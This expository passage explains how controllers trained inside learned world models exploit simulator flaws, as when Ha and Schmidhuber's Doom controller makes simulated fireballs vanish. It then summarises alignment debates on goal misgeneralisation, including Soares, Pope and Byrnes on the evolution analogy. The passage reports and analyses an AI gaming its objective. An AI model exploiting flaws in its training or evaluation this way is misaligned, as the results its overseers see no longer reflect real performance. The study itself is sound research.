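A search inside a model can also exploit the model's mistakes. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a network to simulate a scene from the video game Doom, using recordings of an agent that moved at random. In this scene, monsters across the room shoot fireballs, and the player scores a point for every time step it survives, up to 2,100. The network learned to predict a compressed version of the next image and whether the player would die. Ha and Schmidhuber then used CMA-ES to evolve a small controller entirely inside the simulator, and tested it in the real game.

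In early experiments, the controller found ways to move that stopped the simulated monsters from firing during some runs. When a fireball started to form, the controller could move in a way that made the fireball disappear. These tricks don't work in the real game. The controller had access to the simulator's whole internal state, which made such flaws easier to find than they would be for a player who sees only the screen.

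Ha and Schmidhuber made the simulator harder to exploit by making its predictions more random. A setting called the temperature controls the amount of randomness:

| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller was almost perfect in the simulator, but in the real game it did slightly worse than a random agent, which scored 210. With so little randomness, the simulated monsters failed to shoot no matter what the controller did, so dodging brought no advantage and the controller didn't need a clever trick to score well. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller did better in the real game than in the simulator. It also beat the previous best reported score of 820, though its results varied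 widely (standard deviation 556). At 1.30, the simulator was so difficult that the controller learned less.

A model can also omit details that the task depends on. *World Model Agents (2021)*, a small project that applied the same design to the game Ms. Pac-Man, found that the compressed images reproduced the maze perfectly but left out the ghosts, which kill the player. Ha and Schmidhuber think harder tasks will require repeated rounds in which the controller explores the real environment and engineers retrain the model on what the controller encounters. Engineers correct surrogates in the same way.

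### The evolution analogy in AI alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Some alignment researchers treat human evolution as a warning. Natural selection favoured genes that led to more descendants, but it produced people who want many other things and invented contraception. An AI system might similarly acquire goals that match its designers' intentions during training but not afterwards. Nate Soares, one of these researchers, calls one version of this a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly extend to new situations but its alignment does not.

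The participant in the 2022 debate who called evolution "not even model-free" thought it was an imperfect analogy for model-based AI. In their view, evolution selects whole policies by how well they reproduce, whereas training a model-based AI system can select a world model and a reward function separately. The system then uses both to choose a plan. It can test the plan against its world model in situations that never arose in training, limited only by its computing power. Its goals should therefore carry over to new conditions better than those of a directly selected policy.

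But the participant didn't think this would be nearly enough. The reward function has to capture something complicated, and the data used to learn it may contain systematic errors. Experience can correct a false world model, but its errors may be confined to a few places where mistakes are disastrous. If we want an agent to find nourishing food and it learns to value sweetness instead, a good world model will let it find artificial sweetener more efficiently than an agent with fixed habits would.

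The objection that evolution produced brains that learn also applies here, because those brains came with their own reward circuitry. The participant replied that "policy" included the learning algorithm, and that organisms did not have to learn at all.

This rejoinder is right about the search process, but the objection is a problem for the original argument. Humans have world models and reward systems, and can test plans in imagination, yet their goals differ from reproduction. Building a system from separate parts therefore doesn't guarantee that it will have the intended goals. The more important difference may be that engineers can train and examine each part, which natural selection could not do. The argument also applies less clearly to language models trained with methods such as GRPO, which adjust the policy directly.

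Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that human evolution provides no evidence for a sharp left turn in AI. He estimates that a brain makes over a billion small updates in the twenty years of a generation, while the genome gets one. Before culture, nearly everything an animal learned disappeared when it died. Even if culture preserved only a ten-thousandth of what each generation learned, it would accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. Human abilities could therefore increase suddenly once culture existed. AI developers don't discard billions of learning steps after each adjustment to the design, so Pope doesn't think AI could make a similar jump by preserving learning that is now lost.

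Pope also rejects the lesson about goals. Pope argues that people learn to love ice cream from the reward of eating it during their own lives, not from training in prehistoric Africa. Pope therefore thinks that the way people's values form during their lives is a better guide to AI training than evolution is. One critic replied that any learner can find many rules that fit its training data but fail elsewhere, and that evolution is still an example of this.

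Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience, agrees with Pope that evolution is too different from AI training to teach many detailed lessons. In 2025 he proposed another comparison, in which an imaginary designer builds the human brain 100,000 years ago. She gives people a taste for sugar and an interest in exploring, checks that these work well in Africa, and leaves. When she returns today, she finds people drinking cola and exploring video game worlds. The drives haven't changed, but people have used their intelligence to create options she never tested.

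Byrnes thinks the same could happen with AI systems that keep making discoveries on their own. Pope had already objected to comparisons that put programmers in evolution's place, because programmers choose their methods for different reasons. But any designer could fail to anticipate what a learning system will discover, so Byrnes's concern doesn't depend on how evolution works. He accepts that engineers could supervise a system while it runs, which the designer in his example did not do, but he doubts that tests before release would give much confidence. A planner could use its world model to predict the result of a newly discovered option, but it would still evaluate that result with its existing reward function.
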